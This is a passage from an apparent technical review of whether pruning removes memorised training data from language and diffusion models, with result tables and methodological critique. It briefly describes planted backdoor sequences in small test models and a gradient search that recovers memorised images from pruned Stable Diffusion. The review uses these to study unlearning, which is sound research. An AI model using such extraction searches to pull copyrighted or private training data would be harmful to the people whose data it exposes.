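Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the gates on one part of each benchmark and measured performance on another. This rules out simple overfitting to the same articles, but both parts of WikiText come from Wikipedia. Learning which of 1,200 heads to keep can adapt a model to Wikipedia's style, which may be why perplexity improved. They report each pruned model's performance only on the benchmark that selected its heads, so it is unknown whether pruning weakened other abilities, such as recalling facts or following a long document.

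#### Why recall falls

In the unpruned GPT-2-XL, attention heads put more than 95 per cent of their attention on a single token 1.76 times as often in memorised passages as in others. Pruning reduced that ratio to 1.32. Different heads also attended to the same token more often when the passage was memorised.

The model also became less confident on memorised passages. A language model scores each possible next token, and a larger gap between the top two scores means it favours the first more strongly. In Pythia 2.8B, the average gap on memorised passages fell from 8.79 to 3.60. A gap of 8.79 makes the top token about 6,600 times as probable as the second, compared with about 37 times for a gap of 3.60. On other passages, the gap fell only from 2.01 to 1.86.

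Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that removing heads weakens a shared signal towards the memorised continuation, but note that the evidence is only correlational. They also did not match the two sets of passages for predictability. Memorised text often includes standard wording, which a model would predict confidently anyway.

A shortage of weights is unlikely to explain the drop in recall after pruning. At 32 tokens each and 16 bits per token, the 5,540 continuations that GPT-2-XL recalled amount to fewer than three million bits. The model still has more than a billion weights after losing 729 heads. It also was not retrained, whereas Jin and colleagues' small networks had to leave wrong labels unfitted during retraining.

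### Removing weights and neurons from language models

Ordinary pruning by weight size also reduces recall, but with a visible drawback. In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) removed weights from Pythia models without retraining them and tested recall on 5,000 training passages. The table gives their averages for Pythia 12B across two pruning levels (35 and 45 per cent) and four prompt lengths.

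| Weights removed | Passages recalled | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 7.42 |
| Smallest in each layer | 1.6% | 8.06 |
| Smallest across the model | 1.4% | 8.20 |
| Smallest in attention only | 0.8% | 10.79 |
| Smallest in the last quarter of layers | 1.0% | 8.33 |

Pruning only the attention layers reduced recall the most and harmed predictions the most. Gupta and colleagues take the drop in recall as a sign that attention layers store a lot of information, but they had no random control, so the drop could instead reflect general damage to the model. Their figures for small models are also unreliable, since the unpruned 410-million-weight model recalled about 1.5 per cent of passages in one set of runs and 0.5 per cent in another.

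Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, found a better trade-off by bypassing attention in one layer at a time, so that each position received information only from itself. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, doing this in the last quarter of the layers clearly reduced recall but barely affected benchmark scores. Early layers mattered more for general ability. Attention in late layers may help retrieve a passage that the model stores elsewhere. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro note that the feed-forward parts of each layer, which they left intact, store much of a model's factual and memorised knowledge.

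#### Where pruning methods fail

A comparison on very small models shows that even methods aimed at known memorised sequences can fail. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) used TinyMem, a set of tests that Sakarvadia and colleagues built from small models with planted sequences. Some models learn number sequences in which each term follows from the last by a fixed rule, and others learn Wikipedia text. The planted sequences contain either "noise", which changes some entries by one, or a "backdoor", which repeats a single token after a trigger.

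The first three methods in the table switch off neurons linked to the planted sequences. Subnet learns a mask that selects the weights needed to reproduce those sequences, then deletes those weights. BalancedSubnet adds a term that discourages the mask from selecting weights needed for other sequences.

| Method | Number sequences with noise: recall | Accuracy | Wikipedia with backdoor: recall | Perplexity |
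|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 97.0% | 100% | 58.5 |
| Hard Concrete | 0% | 75.0% | 100% | 70.9 |
| Slimming | 0% | 63.3% | 100% | 70.4 |
| Activations | 0% | 60.2% | 100% | 71.0 |
| Subnet | 20.3% | 96.9% | 94.9% | 70.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.7% | 92.0% | 0% | 71.9 |

Three methods of switching off neurons eliminated recall of the noisy number sequences but lowered accuracy by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the Wikipedia backdoor, they made predictions worse without stopping any recall. A backdoor, like a systematic labelling error, is a simple rule that many training examples share. BalancedSubnet was the only pruning method in the table that worked in both cases.

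The size of these losses depends heavily on how researchers tune the methods. In Sakarvadia and colleagues' tests, Hard Concrete kept 94.7 per cent accuracy on the noisy number sequences but left recall at 9.1 per cent, while BalancedSubnet kept 96.1 per cent accuracy with almost no recall. Zhang and colleagues also compared these methods with their own, which adjusts activations instead of deleting anything.

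Results on larger models were no more consistent. BalancedSubnet cut recall in Pythia 2.8B from 53 to 6 per cent, but perplexity rose from 21.8 to 31.5. In Pythia 6.9B it reduced recall only from 89 to 87 per cent, while Slimming lowered it to 33 per cent with slightly better perplexity. A method's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

### Pruning image generators

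A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. It can memorise its training images and produce near-copies of them. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) offers a version of the capacity argument for such models. With a finite training set, the function that exactly minimises the training loss reproduces the training images. The paper constructs a network that approximates this function with a number of non-zero weights roughly proportional to the number of training images. It also constructs a network for the true denoising function, and the size of this network does not depend on the number of images.

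Both results give sizes that are sufficient, not necessary, so they do not prove that a small network must generalise. The second size grows like ε^(−d/2β), where ε is the permitted error, d is the number of values in an image and β measures how smooth the data distribution is. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072. With ε = 0.1 and β = 2, the formula gives 10⁷⁶⁸ weights, far more than it takes to memorise any real dataset.

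The experiment is more informative. The researchers trained a transformer-based diffusion model with 72 attention heads on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They measured how sensitive the training loss was to each head, giving more weight to the low-noise steps, and removed the heads that mattered least. They then fine-tuned the model on the same images for 5,000 steps. They counted a generated image as memorised if its nearest training image was at most a third as far away as the second nearest. In the table, FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

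| Heads removed | Memorised images | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 15.5 |
| Least important 20% | 68.6% | 15.1 |
| Random 20% | 66.9% | 17.1 |
| Least important 40% | 58.6% | 16.5 |
| Random 40% | 55.7% | 20.2 |

Removing the least important fifth of the heads reduced memorisation by five percentage points without lowering image quality by this measure. Removing two-fifths reduced it by 15 points, but most generated images were still memorised. As with language models, removing heads at random reduced memorisation slightly more but lowered quality. Like Optimal Brain Damage, pruning by importance score keeps whatever lowers the training loss, including memorisation. The experiment had no unpruned model with the same extra training, so it does not isolate the effect of removing heads.

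### Hidden or erased

A model that no longer produces an image from its original caption may still contain the image. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image diffusion model, using captions known to trigger copies of training images. They pruned the model with two existing methods. NeMo removes neurons that respond unusually strongly to one of these captions, and Wanda removes the individual weights that matter most for it.

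They then searched for other inputs that would make the pruned model reproduce each image. A text-to-image model first converts a caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They started from the caption's embedding and adjusted its numbers over 50 steps of gradient descent. The table shows the share of images for which at least one of ten attempts produced a close copy.

| Model and pruning | Original caption | After the search |
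|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

Because the search uses the image as its target, it might force a model to produce any image. Kowalczuk and colleagues checked this with images that the model had not memorised. Fifty search steps produced almost no close copies of them, and reliable copying took more than 500. The pruned models therefore still held information about the memorised images that they did not have about others.

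Raising Wanda's share of deleted weights from 1 to 10 per cent removed the images but seriously damaged the model's ability to generate others. Repeating NeMo on the newly found embeddings still left images recoverable. For one image, all 100 searches from random starting embeddings succeeded, and the embeddings they found were as widely scattered as the starting points. Different embeddings for the same image also led the pruning methods to select different weights, so there was no single small set of weights to delete.

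Changing all the weights worked better than deleting a few, and it did not make the model sparse. Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model so that the embeddings they had found produced images similar but not identical to the memorised ones. After five passes, the search recovered only 2 per cent of the memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6.

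#### What remains in pruned language models

Nobody has run an equivalent search on the language models with missing heads, but several findings suggest that these models still contain much of the text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro describe their method as an inference-time change, not as unlearning, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone with the full model can switch the heads back on. Permanently deleting the heads would prevent that, but it would not block other ways of recovering the passages. The pruned GPT-2-XL recalled 6 per cent as many passages as the original model at k = 16 and 23 per cent as many at k = 50, although the longer prompts also required longer exact continuations. The Pythia models showed no such trend.

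Greedy decoding can also miss a passage that the model nearly recalls. If the right token ranks second at just one position, the passage counts as not recalled, but a user who samples several continuations may still get all of it. The test also misses near-copies. When Zhang and colleagues applied their own method weakly to Pythia 2.8B, exact recall fell from 54 to 25 per cent, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning but not exact rose from 31 to 36 per cent. An exact-match count would miss the same change in a pruned model, although their method was not pruning.

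Storing every weight less precisely does not erase the text either. In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) reduced the weights of a Pythia model with one billion weights from 16 bits to 4. The model still recalled 72 per cent of the passages it had recalled at 16 bits, and perplexity rose only from 7.58 to 7.90. Sasi argues that recall is more fragile than general ability because it fell by a larger proportion. But recall requires 32 correct tokens in a row, while perplexity is an average per token, so recall would fall faster even if every token were damaged equally.

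Pruning a trained model therefore seems mainly to reduce access to memorised content. It can destroy some of that content, as the heavier version of Wanda did, but only by damaging much else in the model. By contrast, a network retrained at very high sparsity may never relearn the examples, as happened with wrong labels. None of these studies retrained a language model that way. A good test would be to retrain one at very high sparsity, then search for prompts that make it reproduce the training passages, with unseen passages as a control.
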